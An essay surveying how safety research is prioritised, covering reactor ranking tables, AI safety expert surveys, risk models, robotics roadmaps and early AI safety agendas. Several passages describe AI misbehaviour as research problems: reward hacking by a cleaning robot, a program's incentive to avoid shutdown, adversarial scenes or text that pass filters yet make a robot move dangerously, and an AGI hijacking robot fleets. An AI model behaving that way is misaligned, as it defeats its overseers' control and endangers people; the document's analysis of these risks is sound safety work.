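Here is an invented table for an AI-controlled robot that delivers meals in a hospital. Importance and understanding are each rated from 1 to 5, and the research score is importance × (6 − understanding).

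| Hazard | Importance | Understanding | Order by importance | Research score | Order for research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot knocks a patient over | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Battery catches fire | 4 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Robot obeys a stranger's written sign | 3 | 1 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Robot tells a patient the wrong mealtime | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The sign ranks third by importance but first for research, because nobody knows much about it, while engineers have studied battery fires for years. The hospital should still fireproof the charging room, since a low research priority only means that people already know what to do.

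The multiplication is convenient, but it oddly ranks the mealtime above the fire, because items gain points for being poorly understood even when little is at stake. A panel could avoid this by funding only items with an importance of at least 3 and an understanding of at most 2, in which case only the sign would qualify.

A table most easily goes wrong in the understanding column, because a panel that overestimates how well a problem is understood will steer money away from it. A panel of reactor manufacturers would probably have rated fuel cladding as well understood until the Oak Ridge tests showed that they had overestimated how much heat it could take.

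The choice of panel therefore matters a great deal. Ball, Corradini and colleagues list the panel that rated accidents and heat flow in the gas-cooled reactor. Besides the chairman, it had ten members, of whom seven worked at US national laboratories, two at universities and one at France's atomic energy commission. Four of the seven came from Oak Ridge, which also prepared the report. The members were well placed to judge heat flow, but none of them worked for a company that runs reactors, and operators' mistakes were central to the accident at Three Mile Island.

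Researchers have tried to make the ratings less dependent on opinion. *Modified Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) for Uncertainty Analysis* adds a formal procedure in which experts rank items by comparing them in pairs, and it separately ranks how much each uncertainty matters. Yurko and Buongiorno (2011), in *Quantitative Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (QPIRT) for Reactor Safety Analysis*, rank processes by how much they affect the results of the computer program that models the accident. This suits their purpose of finding out how uncertain those results are. But it would have a serious gap as a way to choose research, because a process that the programmers left out cannot affect the results, however dangerous it is.

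The best evidence for ranking tables is that regulators use them. A panel met in April 2019 to discuss chromium-coated fuel and finished its report that June, which is quick compared with the plans described so far. The NRC describes the exercise as instrumental in its guidance to staff, but this doesn't show whether the panel rated the right things highly.

### Asking experts for scores

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, tried to rank research areas across most of technical AI safety in a single survey. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided the field into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them, and 53 did. The survey reports a response rate of 10.6%, though 53 out of 515 is 10.3%.

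Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated, from 1 to 5, how much they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI killing more than 100 people or causing more than $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average ratings for the two statements to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25.

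| Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting new abilities as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 2 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 4 |
| Finding hidden abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 | 6 |
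| Controlling access to models | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 44 |
| Mathematical analysis of how training finds solutions | 2.00 (3) | 2.33 (3) | 4.67 | 76 |

The exact order is not very reliable, because only three people rated the importance of the winning area. All three gave it a 5, and if one of them had answered "neutral" instead, it would have come sixth. The result for hidden abilities is much more reliable, because sixteen people rated that area and they agreed more closely than the raters of any other area. The broad pattern, in which practical testing and monitoring did well and mathematical theory did badly, also looks fairly reliable.

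The survey ranks only 76 areas because the other 29 received too few ratings. The unranked areas include all those on fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability, and all those on systems other than language models. Robot safety is one of them, so a funder can't use the ranking to decide whether to fund it.

This gap probably began with the list of areas, which O'Brien and colleagues drew up mainly from a review of problems with large language models. They then invited the leading authors from the papers they cited as examples in each area. They noticed the thin coverage and invited 45 more experts in the neglected categories, but still had to drop the 29 areas. They suggest paying respondents next time.

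People who rate the areas they know may also favour their own. All but one of the 53 respondents found at least one area both important and tractable, which O'Brien and colleagues read as a strong signal to funders. It might equally show that researchers think their own work is worth doing. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check. The three people who rated the bottom area presumably chose it because they knew something about it, yet they gave it an average of 2 for importance, which is slight evidence against this bias. Different people also rated different areas, so one area can rank above another because its raters were more generous. For the next survey, O'Brien and colleagues propose asking people for their specialities and including these in the analysis.

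The survey's formula favours research that $10 million can visibly improve in two years, whereas a ranking table favours areas that nobody understands. Research that must be done in many successive steps will usually score badly in the survey. Controlling access to models had one of the highest importance ratings but came 44th, because the raters doubted that $10 million would help. O'Brien and colleagues list such areas separately and suggest them to governments, which can spend more and wait longer. They chose the $10 million figure, and a funder with $100 million should expect a different order.

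### How "AI Security Priorities" reached 18 areas

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, used fewer people and more stages. Their subject is narrower: protecting AI systems from theft and attack, and protecting everyone else from attacks that use AI. They invited 30 experts to an interview, spoke to five, and drew up 60 possible projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop to suggest others. After the organisers merged the duplicates there were 68, and the participants rated the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort that each project would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The formula was:

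cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

A project with three existing rivals gets a quarter of the score it would get with none. The count of rivals leaves out most secret work inside companies and governments, so some crowded areas look empty.

Before averaging, Gekker and colleagues converted the importance ratings of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match how the scoring guide had described them. The conversion can change how projects rank. If all 14 participants give one project a 4, it averages 10. If three of them give another project a 5 and the other eleven give it a 3, it averages about 22, although its average on the original scale is lower (3.4 against 4). This is reasonable if a 5 means ten times as much as a 4, but it makes the result depend heavily on two or three people. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion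 may amplify extreme ratings.

They then took the top ten projects for importance and the top ten for cost-effectiveness. One project appeared on both lists according to the published scores (two according to the text), which left 19. They merged three projects about sharing information into one, leaving 17, and added the next most cost-effective project, government background checks for staff with access to sensitive AI. The 18 areas fall under four themes: strategy and policy, cooperation between government and companies, security engineering, and the control of AI agents.

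The two lists differ greatly. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI ranked first for importance. An online hub of security guides and training materials ranked first for cost-effectiveness, though it had the lowest importance score of the 20 projects with published scores. Both results are defensible, since the hub is cheap and hardly anyone was building one. If Gekker and colleagues had published only one list, readers could not have seen how much the rankings depend on the choice of measure.

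Some of the authors could also profit from the results. Three work for Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems, and two own shares in it. Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. Two of the three most cost-effective projects, protocols for auditing AI companies and specifications for expert test attacks, match services that Irregular sells. Other experts supplied the ratings, so the overlap does not prove that anyone biased them.

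Gekker and colleagues disclose all of this at length. RAND, the research institute that employed several of the authors, gave the full disclosure to peer reviewers with no financial interest in the outcome and asked them to look for features of the method that might favour the companies. Gekker and colleagues say research has found that reviewers read more critically when they know about an author's conflicts of interest, which is some evidence for this remedy. But reviewers see the exercise only after it is over, so they cannot change who is invited to the workshop.

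### Working backwards from an accident

Scores give little indication of why a piece of research would prevent harm, but an analyst who starts from the harm has to explain why. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, recommend a simple version of this approach called the fishbone method, in which the analyst writes down the disaster, asks how it might occur, asks the same about each answer, and draws the branches. The *Reactor Safety Study* used fault trees to do this for reactors and included probabilities.

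*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent method of this kind for AI, applied so far mostly to cyberattacks. Analysts choose a few representative scenarios and split each into the number of attempts, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. Historical records give a baseline, and experts use an AI system's test results to estimate how much the system would raise each number. A computer then draws many random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the yearly damage. The model also shows which steps hold attackers back, and therefore which to protect.

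Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals attack hospital computers 100 times a year and get in 20% of the time. Once in, they avoid detection 10% of the time, and when they do, they cause serious damage 50% of the time. That makes 100 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5, or one serious attack a year. An AI system that made undetected attackers certain to cause serious damage would double this number, while one that made attackers undetectable would multiply it by ten. Research on detection therefore deserves priority if AI is likely to help criminals hide.

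As in the reactor study, the weak point is the assumption that the steps are independent. Jackson and colleagues report that most current models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified, because an AI system that writes good malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. In the example, 20% and 10% might be averages over two equally likely cases, a weak AI system and a strong one. With the weak system, the criminals get in 10% of the time and then succeed in hiding 5% of the time. With the strong one, the figures are 30% and 15%. The expected number of serious attacks is then 1.25 a year instead of one, or 2.25 if the system turns out to be strong.

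*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes *Bayesian networks* as one remedy. An analyst draws an arrow from each cause to its effects and estimates the probability of every effect under every combination of its causes. The network can then represent the AI system's strength as influencing several steps at once. However, this requires many estimates. A yes-or-no event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024. Experts who struggled to estimate three numbers are unlikely to do better with a thousand, and Jackson and colleagues report scepticism at their workshop about whether the extra detail is worthwhile when the data are so poor.

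All of this also takes a lot of time. The NRC faced the same problem when it wanted a full risk assessment of plants that were shut down or running at low power. It first used a ranking table to decide which conditions and hazards the assessment should cover. AI analysts could similarly use the quick method to choose scenarios and the slow one to examine them.

Nobody can check the final number against experience, because the catastrophes have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of the model instead. Researchers already run trials in which novice hackers attempt a task with an AI system's help, and they can compare the measured improvement with the experts' guess for that step. This seems the most promising remedy, since it can show that an estimate is wrong. Another is to build several models on different assumptions. If their estimates of the total damage differ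 but the same defence ranks first in all of them, a funder can still act on the ranking.

Few experts understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so analysts have looked for substitutes. Good general forecasters have matched specialists on some estimates, but it is unclear whether they could do so on questions this technical. Some teams have asked language models to answer as experts would. The answers can correlate closely with those of human experts, but they vary between models and are biased towards well-documented subjects. The method is also circular, because it uses AI systems to judge how dangerous AI systems are.

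### Unranked lists and hazards that nobody names

Many roadmaps avoid these problems by not ranking research areas. O'Brien and colleagues note that several good overviews of AI safety, including the list from the 2025 Singapore meeting, describe research areas without putting them in order. They worry that, without a ranking, funders will follow the most visible laboratories and current fashion. The worry is fair, but a ranking can also mislead, especially if changing a single answer would reorder it. A sensible compromise is to sort the areas into a few broad groups and publish the number of raters and how much they disagreed.

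An omission from the list is worse than a low rank, because no rating can correct it. Respondents to the 2025 survey named 16 further research areas, too late for anyone to score them. The security workshop asked for additions before the scoring, which is the better order, and its list grew from 60 projects to 68 even after merging. Asking more people therefore turns up omissions, but it doesn't show how many remain.

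A method ecologists use to count fish can give a rough estimate of how many hazards have been missed. Two panels draw up lists separately. If each names 20 hazards and ten appear on both lists, each panel has found about half of what the other found, which suggests about 40 hazards in all. The panels have named 30 between them, so perhaps ten are missing. The true number is probably higher, because experts who read the same papers tend to overlook the same things. Neither of the AI exercises tried this method, which would have required little more than a second meeting.

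*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) describes a systematic method intended to find overlooked hazards. Assessors go through what an AI system can do, what it knows, what its surroundings allow it to do and which parts of society it could affect, and ask how each might lead to harm. They do this instead of starting from well-known disasters, and they count harm both from systems that fail and from systems that work well. They then trace the paths from the system to the harm and from the harm back to the system, and estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten.

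This is an improvement on asking people what worries them, but Wisakanto and colleagues explain why it cannot be complete. Engineers can list the components of a power grid and look up how often each one fails, but nobody can do that with a neural network, and an AI system may fail in ways its designers never considered. Jackson and colleagues warn that a model of a few scenarios may give only a lower bound on the total risk. Such a figure can help a funder compare two defences, but it cannot show that a system is safe.

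Wisakanto and colleagues advise assessors to leave an ample margin for unforeseen risks. Research funders can similarly leave part of their budget unassigned, so that when an unlisted hazard appears, researchers can start work on it without waiting for the next roadmap.

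## What robotics roadmaps have contained

The EURON Roboethics Roadmap of 2006, the first plan of its kind for robotics, was meant to list the ethical problems that robots might cause so that other people could study them. It did not rank the problems. EURON, the European robotics network, had paid for a workshop on the subject in Genoa from 27 February to 3 March 2006. Veruggio (2006), in *EURON Roboethics Roadmap*, explains that the organisers chose participants for their earlier work on the ethics of technology, their interest in applied ethics and their openness to other cultures. They asked each participant for a major contribution on a field he or she knew well.

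More than 50 scientists and technologists, from the humanities as well as the sciences, contributed to the 42-page document. Veruggio called it preliminary and invited parliaments, companies, laboratories, professional bodies and the media to improve it, but the July 2006 release is marked "restricted circulation" at the top of every page.

### Ten years ahead, and people only

Veruggio's roadmap covered the next ten years, because its contributors thought they could reasonably infer that much from the robots of 2006. They considered it premature to discuss robots with consciousness, free will or emotions, so they did not examine whether robots deserve rights or whether people would be treating them as slaves. They cited the philosopher Luciano Floridi, who held that a machine can do good or evil without having a mind, and J. Storrs Hall, who expected robots to become morally better than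 people. But Veruggio limited the roadmap to the ethics of the people who design, make and use robots.

That limit was sensible, because a manufacturer can do something about who is able to switch a robot off but not about whether the robot minds. The ten-year horizon is harder to defend. EURON's technical roadmap covered 20 years, so the engineers were planning a second decade of machines whose dangers nobody in Genoa had considered. Veruggio meant the ethical and technical roadmaps to belong together, and the ethical one took its list of fields from the technical one with few changes.

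In the roadmap's short section on the precautionary principle, Veruggio observes that people already entrust parts of their health and security to machines. He advises professionals who work on sensitive technologies to apply the principle, and quotes the Wingspread statement's wording of it. He then derives further rules from it, including informed consent, non-discrimination and data protection. He does not explain how these rules follow from the principle, and the reasoning is hard to reconstruct. Data protection, for example, is a good rule even when the harm from a leak is fully known, so it does not depend on scientific uncertainty. He also gives no way to decide when a threat is serious enough to act on, or who should act.

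### Eight fields of robotics

For each field, the contributors listed benefits, problems and recommendations. This table gives the main ones.

| Field | Benefits | Problems | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Help with difficult tasks; support for ageing societies | Unpredictable behaviour; hijacking; lost jobs; emotional attachment | International technical and legal rules for commercial robots |
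| Industrial robots | Faster and more precise work; fewer people in dangerous jobs | Lost jobs; unreliable equipment | Retraining and education |
| Home robots and intelligent houses | Better quality of life; more security | Addiction; loss of privacy; unpredictable learning; unclear liability | Updated safety standards; privacy laws; checks on lonely users' mental health |
| Networked robots | Teams that keep working after losing members | Hacking; unpredictable teams; dependence on complex systems | Updated standards for tolerating faults |
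| Outdoor robots | Rescue, mining, farming and exploration | Over-exploitation of the planet; conversion into weapons | Research on environmental effects |
| Health care | Precise surgery; faster recovery; independence for patients | Cost; breakdowns that could kill | A joint committee with bioethicists; high reliability |
| Military robots | Military superiority; fewer deaths in the army that has them | Confusion in complex battles; unpredictable learning; unclear liability | Public debate; working groups on international rules |
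| Education and entertainment | Creativity; help for autistic children | Confusion between real and artificial; addiction | Checks on the effects on children and on product safety |

The advice on humanoids is the most detailed. The contributors wanted standards committees to set up working groups on five subjects: letting operators limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly, preventing illegal use with hardware and software keys, logging the robot's behaviour with a recorder like an aircraft's black box, giving every robot a serial number, and encrypting the personal data it collects.

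Much of this came from a worry that robots which learn from their surroundings and their own experience may do things their designers can't predict, even if they aren't conscious. The contributors listed unpredictability as a problem in four of the eight fields: humanoids, home robots, networked robots and military robots. But they never recommended research on how to test a robot that learns. They left the problem to standards committees, which can't write a test until someone knows how to perform it. The rule about limiting autonomy doesn't solve the problem either, because an operator who waits for a guarantee might never let a learning robot act alone.

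The contributors expected household robots to clean, look after children and assist old people. Eventually, they expected the robots to merge with the house into a single machine spread through every room. They also proposed monitoring the mental health of lonely people in such houses, which is one of the few proposals that researchers could have started work on immediately.

The health care entry covers surgical robots, artificial limbs and organs, and assistants for patients. It lists the surgeon's dexterity twice, once as something robots restore and once as something they reduce. Both may be true, since a robot can steady a surgeon's hand while reducing the sense of touch. Trials could measure the net effect, but the contributors did not ask for any.

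The benefits and problems listed in the military entry are also in tension. One benefit is that unemotional robots might behave more ethically than soldiers, and one problem is that robots can't cope with the disorder of a hostile setting. A robot without emotions may still shoot the wrong person if it can't interpret its surroundings. The contributors recommended debate, critical thinking among roboticists and compliance with international rules, but proposed no limit on any weapon.

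Veruggio wrote that robotics "has not yet been affected by practical ethical cases". That overlooked industrial accidents such as the death of Robert Williams, a worker killed by a robot at a Ford plant in Michigan in 1979. The entry on industrial robots mentions lost jobs and unreliable equipment, but not injuries to people who work beside the robots.

The roadmap ends with four general proposals: to bring robot ethics to the European Union's ethics advisers, build a community like the one around bioethics, open a special interest group inside EURON, and encourage public discussion. It has no budget or deadlines. It is a good list of hazards but a thin research plan, because most of the recommended research is monitoring for harm after people have started using the robots.

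### Roadmaps for better robots

Most robotics roadmaps are plans for progress and sales. In Europe, an industry-led project compiled EUROP's *Robotic Visions to 2020 and Beyond* (2009) with funding from the European Commission. A partnership between the Commission and the robotics community produced its successor, SPARC's *Strategic Research Agenda For Robotics in Europe 2014-2020*. After the introduction and background, the agenda has chapters on markets (18 pages), applications (32 pages), technologies (17 pages), and goals and targets, but none on safety.

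The chapter titles show that nobody organised the plan around what might go wrong. The chapters themselves may still discuss risks, because engineers who plan a surgical robot have to think about injuries. The European Commission said the plan aimed for a world-leading position in the robotics market and should also help policymakers resolve legal and ethical issues. The European robotics association, euRobotics, gave those issues to a separate group of experts, which dealt with public fears about jobs and privacy.

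The American series, *From Internet to Robotics*, began in 2009, and universities have produced a new edition about every four years. *A Roadmap for U.S. Robotics* (2013) opens under the heading "Robotics as a Key Economic Enabler". That edition updated the chapters on manufacturing, health care and service robots and added space and defence, according to the Future Skills Centre's *A roadmap for US robotics*. The 2016 edition was intended to keep the United States in the lead, UC San Diego reported.

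The latest edition, *A Roadmap for US Robotics* (2024), had more than 100 contributors and has the theme "Robotics for a Better Tomorrow". Its main concerns, according to ERVA's *2024 Robotics Roadmap Now Available*, are advances in AI, the shortage of workers and sustainability. IEEE-USA InSight's *Navigating the Future* lists recommendations to unify federal funding programmes, help American companies compete and train more workers. Henrik Christensen, a computer scientist at UC San Diego who has led much of the series, published a worldwide roadmap for 2025 to 2035 in June 2026. The first headline finding in Robohub's *Global Robotics Technology Roadmap* is that the robotics market was worth $53.2 billion in 2024 and is on course to reach $178.7 billion by 2033.

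These documents cover which robots people will buy, what the robots must be able to do, and who will pay for the research. They have most of what the Genoa document lacks, including targets and government sponsors, but they treat safety as secondary. EURON was right to want a single framework combining the ethical and technical roadmaps. If the technical timetable had included a date for home robots that learn, someone could have set an earlier date for knowing how to test them.

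### Robots that run on modern AI

Floridi also co-wrote the 2025 policy paper by Perlo and colleagues, who sort the dangers of embodied AI into physical, informational, economic and social ones. They divide these into twelve narrower risks and check whether existing policies for classical robots, self-driving vehicles and virtual agents cover each one. They find a serious lack of rules for all three technologies on five of the twelve risks: lost jobs, inequality, concentrated power, human attachment to robots, and the transformation of society as a whole.

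Robots pose several specific physical dangers. A robot might set a full glass of milk on a tilted table because it fails to predict that the glass will slide. A robot trained in a simulation may fail in a real room because the simulation left something out, a problem engineers call the reality gap. Many new robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions directly into movements. An attacker could arrange a scene or write a text that passes an image or text filter but makes the robot move dangerously.

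Unlike the Genoa contributors, Perlo and colleagues turn such dangers into research tasks. They want tests of the whole process from image to movement, studies of how robots with different goals behave in the same space, and motors that are harder to hack. They also want national authorities to certify robots before public use, with stricter tests for a driverless limousine than for a toy. But they do not say which research should come first or how to fund it, and they concede that effective technical remedies may arrive only after the risks have become widespread.

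Perlo and colleagues also recommend black-box recorders, 19 years after Genoa. By then the European Union had rules about keeping such records, which they call contradictory because one law requires keeping them for a year and another for at least six months. A manufacturer that keeps everything for a year satisfies both. They also raise the harder problem that a recorder in someone's home is another device a thief could break into.

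*Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a RAND paper by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), focuses on the hijacking of robots. They imagine a future with millions of robots in homes, streets and warehouses, and with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. An attacker using an AGI, or the AGI acting on its own, might take over many robots at once through a shared flaw or a software update. In their most detailed scenario, drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, an area where about a million people live or work, while other vehicles block the roads. Vermeer and colleagues give no probability for any of this and acknowledge that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

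Robotics roadmaps have proposed starting with safe design, then adding security, and then laws. One proposal is to give a robot no more ability than its job requires, which limits the harm that a hacked vacuum cleaner, for example, could do. Another is to let robots install software only while plugged into an authorised charging station. A third is that a malfunctioning robot should first avoid people, then avoid critical infrastructure, and then go somewhere safe and wait for repair.

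Some of these measures work against each other. Vermeer and colleagues would ban most wireless connections, but they would also require an encrypted channel for authorised controllers and receivers for keep-away and shutdown signals. The authorities could use these to stop a hijacked fleet, but anyone who stole the access codes could take command of a fleet. Researchers should study which danger is greater before millions of robots have the receivers. Vermeer and colleagues admit that their policies involve trade-offs, and that almost any general restriction on what robots can do has an economic cost. They want to start now because designs are cheap to change while robots are few, as Collingridge argued.

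### Why an emergency stop can make a robot fall

In June 2024 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) set up a study group on standards for humanoid robots, chaired by Aaron Prather of ASTM International, a standards organisation. In ANSI's *IEEE Announces Study Group to Focus on Humanoid Robots Standards Needs* (2024), Prather explains that standards bodies used to wait until a robot was on the market, but that humanoids were developing too fast for that. Prather and Keller (2025) present the group's findings in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, counting more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies, with an average height of 163 cm and weight of 66 kg.

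The group worries most about balance. A standing machine is stable as long as its centre of mass stays above its support polygon, the area enclosed by its points of contact with the ground. A robot arm bolted to the floor can't tip over, and a cart on four wheels keeps the same support whether or not its motors are running, which is why the usual emergency stop cuts the power. A two-legged robot has a small support polygon that changes with every step, and it stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. Cutting the power may make it collapse on the person who pressed the button. Locking the joints doesn't reliably help, because a robot frozen mid-step topples.

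Existing safety standards commonly require that a stop create no new hazard, which a humanoid often can't manage. Prather and Keller therefore suggest grading robots by how they respond to an emergency stop, a fault or a loss of power:

- At level 0, the robot cuts power to everything.
- At level 1, it applies brakes to absorb its energy of motion.
- At level 2, it curls up to make itself smaller, whatever is around it.
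- At level 3, it looks at its surroundings and moves to a safe position as quickly as it safely can. A more demanding version keeps enough reserve power to do this after the main supply has failed.
- At level 4, it always holds itself so that a sudden collapse would miss anyone nearby.

Level 3 needs a working control system to lower the robot gracefully, but people press an emergency stop when they no longer trust that system. If an attacker has taken over the software, the only options may be to let the robot fall heavily or to leave it under the attacker's control. A separate, simple controller with its own battery might solve this, but someone would have to show that it could bring the robot down safely from any posture. Level 4 needs no working software at the moment of failure, but a robot can't lean away from everyone in a crowd, or from a patient it is lifting out of bed.

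Keeping people at a distance is the simplest protection. As an illustration, Prather and Keller describe a safety zone with a radius equal to the robot's height, stretched in the direction of its motion. When a person enters the zone, the robot plants both feet and stays nearly still. Suppose, with invented speeds, that a person walks towards an average humanoid at 1.5 metres per second, the robot walks towards the person at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot needs one second to notice and stand still. They close two metres in that second, and the robot needs another 1.63 metres, its height, in case it falls. It must start reacting when the person is 3.63 metres away, which is more than the width of most corridors, so in a busy hospital it would spend much of its day standing still.

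Measuring the danger is also difficult. Safety engineers usually rate a protective system by its probability of dangerous failure per hour. That measure suits a relay or a brake, but a humanoid can fall when somebody bumps into it, even if every part is working. Prather and Keller think success rates in realistic situations would be a better measure, and they outline six tests: standing still while being pushed, walking over uneven ground, carrying loads, handling objects, recovering from a fall, and touching or guiding a person.

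Roadmaps that propose tests for robots acknowledge that nobody has shown that robots that pass will do equally well at work, and that the possible combinations of task, floor and disturbance far outnumber the tests anyone could write. Tests also need many trials to show that falls are rare. A robot that completes 300 walks without a fall has shown, with 95% confidence, only that it falls less than about once in 100 walks, so if it makes 100 walks a day, it might still fall daily.

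The limits on how hard a robot may touch a person don't apply to humanoids, because researchers developed them for single arms on stable bases. According to the *Humanoids 2025 Workshop* (2025), held in Seoul in October, researchers still had to settle how to measure stability and whether to judge humanoids against people or against other industrial robots.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting a safety standard for self-balancing robots. ISO lists it as a committee draft that covers only workplaces closed to the public, which excludes most of the places where a falling robot could trap a toddler or a frail old person. ISO refers makers of household robots to its standard for personal care robots, but Prather and Keller point out that this standard does not address self-balancing robots.

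### New questions and old gaps

The 2025 documents add the risk of attackers controlling thousands of robots through one flaw, as well as physical tests that a laboratory could run. They also propose restrictions alongside research, which the Genoa contributors mostly did not. Perlo and colleagues want certification before public use, and Vermeer and colleagues would ban weapons on civilian robots. The IEEE group is less consistent. In one chapter, it calls for an accepted safety standard before humanoids work around the public, but in another, it advises against letting a lack of standards block their adoption entirely.

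Military robots have largely dropped out of robotics roadmaps since 2006, when Veruggio gave them a field of their own. Perlo and colleagues concentrate on civilian uses, Vermeer and colleagues exclude robots that a hostile state builds for war, and none of the nine uses that Prather and Keller assess is military. Each group had reasons to narrow its subject, but together they give robots designed to hurt people less attention than Veruggio did.

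The safety documents also share the faults that reviewers found in the American nanotechnology strategy. None estimates the cost of its research or gives a date by which the answers are needed. Prather and Keller come closest to a plan. They identify stability as the most urgent problem and divide the work, with ASTM leading on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety thresholds, but their table of needed standards has no dates or costs.

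The roadmaps also don't specify how safe a robot has to be. Prather and Keller would let the user and the application determine the threshold for each test, and the others propose no figure. A laboratory could spend years reducing falls from one in 100 walks to one in 10,000 without knowing whether that is safe enough for a nursing home.

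## What AI safety roadmaps have contained

The early AI safety roadmaps largely concerned systems that nobody had built yet, so they relied on guesses about what kind of AI was coming. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) drew on discussions at a conference on the future of AI that year. *AI Magazine* published it, and more than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting it.

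### The 2015 research priorities

Russell and colleagues had in mind programs that perceive their surroundings and choose actions, such as driverless cars and automated traders. They hoped that designers would build these programs from separate modules, for instance one to predict events and another to hold the goals, because engineers could then check each module and combine the guarantees. They divided the computer science into four subjects, three of them with a question attached:

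- Verification means proving that a system meets its formal requirements. ("Did I build the system right?")
- Validity means making sure that a system which meets its requirements doesn't also do something unwanted. ("Did I build the right system?")
- Security means preventing outsiders from manipulating the system.
- Control means keeping people able to correct a system once it is running. ("OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?")

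Verification and validity differ because a proof shows only that a system's behaviour will meet certain requirements if its surroundings meet certain assumptions. A system with a flawless proof can still be unsafe. The assumptions may be false, as when a proof that a car will stop in time assumes a dry road. The requirement may also be wrong. If a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container, it will dump the same dirt and clean it up again all day. Its designers should have required a clean floor. No proof would have caught this mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against.

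Learning makes verification harder still. Russell and colleagues note that the theory of machine learning does offer guarantees, but that they need impractically large numbers of examples. In the simplest version, a program that has chosen one rule out of N possible rules, and has made no mistakes on m random examples, can be trusted with confidence 1 − δ to have an error rate below ε if

m ≥ (ln N + ln(1/δ)) ÷ ε

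A small neural network with a million adjustable numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can take 2^16,000,000 different forms. Its designers would need about 1.1 billion examples without a mistake to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. A driverless car that was wrong 1% of the time would still be dangerous, and the guarantee no longer holds when the car meets conditions unlike those in the examples.

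About half of the short-term agenda was outside computer science. Russell and colleagues wanted economists to forecast which jobs machines would take and in what order, and to study what helps people flourish without work. They wanted lawyers to settle who is liable for accidents. If driverless cars halved America's roughly 40,000 annual road deaths, they wrote, the manufacturers might receive "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". They also asked whether autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, and whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban such weapons.

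The long-term agenda covered the same four computing subjects for systems that might outperform people at most mental work. Russell and colleagues compared this research to home insurance, which is worth buying even if the house will probably never burn down. One question was how to build a system that lets people switch it off. A program that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being shut down, since it can't finish the task afterwards. Another question was how a program that rewrites itself could prove that its successor is safe. Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes this difficult, because a sufficiently powerful formal system can't prove in the obvious way that a similar system is reliable.

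Russell and colleagues' list covered many topics without much depth. They described it as a set of examples, not a complete agenda, and proposed few experiments that a researcher could have run on a neural network within the next month.

### Five problems and a cleaning robot

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to supply those experiments. The six authors, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, thought public discussion of superintelligent machines had become needlessly speculative. They covered only accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design. They mostly assumed the AI would use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it. They illustrated each problem with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

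| Problem | What the robot might do | Proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that route is quicker | Have a program move a block past obstacles that nobody has told it to avoid |
| Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess | Let a program distort its own perceptions and see whether it still pursues the real goal |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away somebody's phone, because it can't ask about every item | Give the reward on only 10% of attempts and see whether the program learns nearly as fast |
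| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop on an electrical socket | Build simulated worlds with varied dangers that a careful program could predict |
| Distributional shift | Use harsh factory chemicals in an office | Train a speech recogniser that knows when noise or an accent is making it unreliable |

Side effects show why these problems are harder than they look. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot gets 10 points for moving a box across the room and one more for saving time by going straight through the vase. If its designers penalise it for changing the room, say by 3 points for a broken vase, it scores higher by going around the vase. But they have to decide what counts as a change. If they compare the room with how it looked at the start, the robot also loses points when a person moves a chair, so it scores higher by stopping the person.

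The designers could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The robot would then receive no penalty for the chair. But doing nothing can be harmful, because a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

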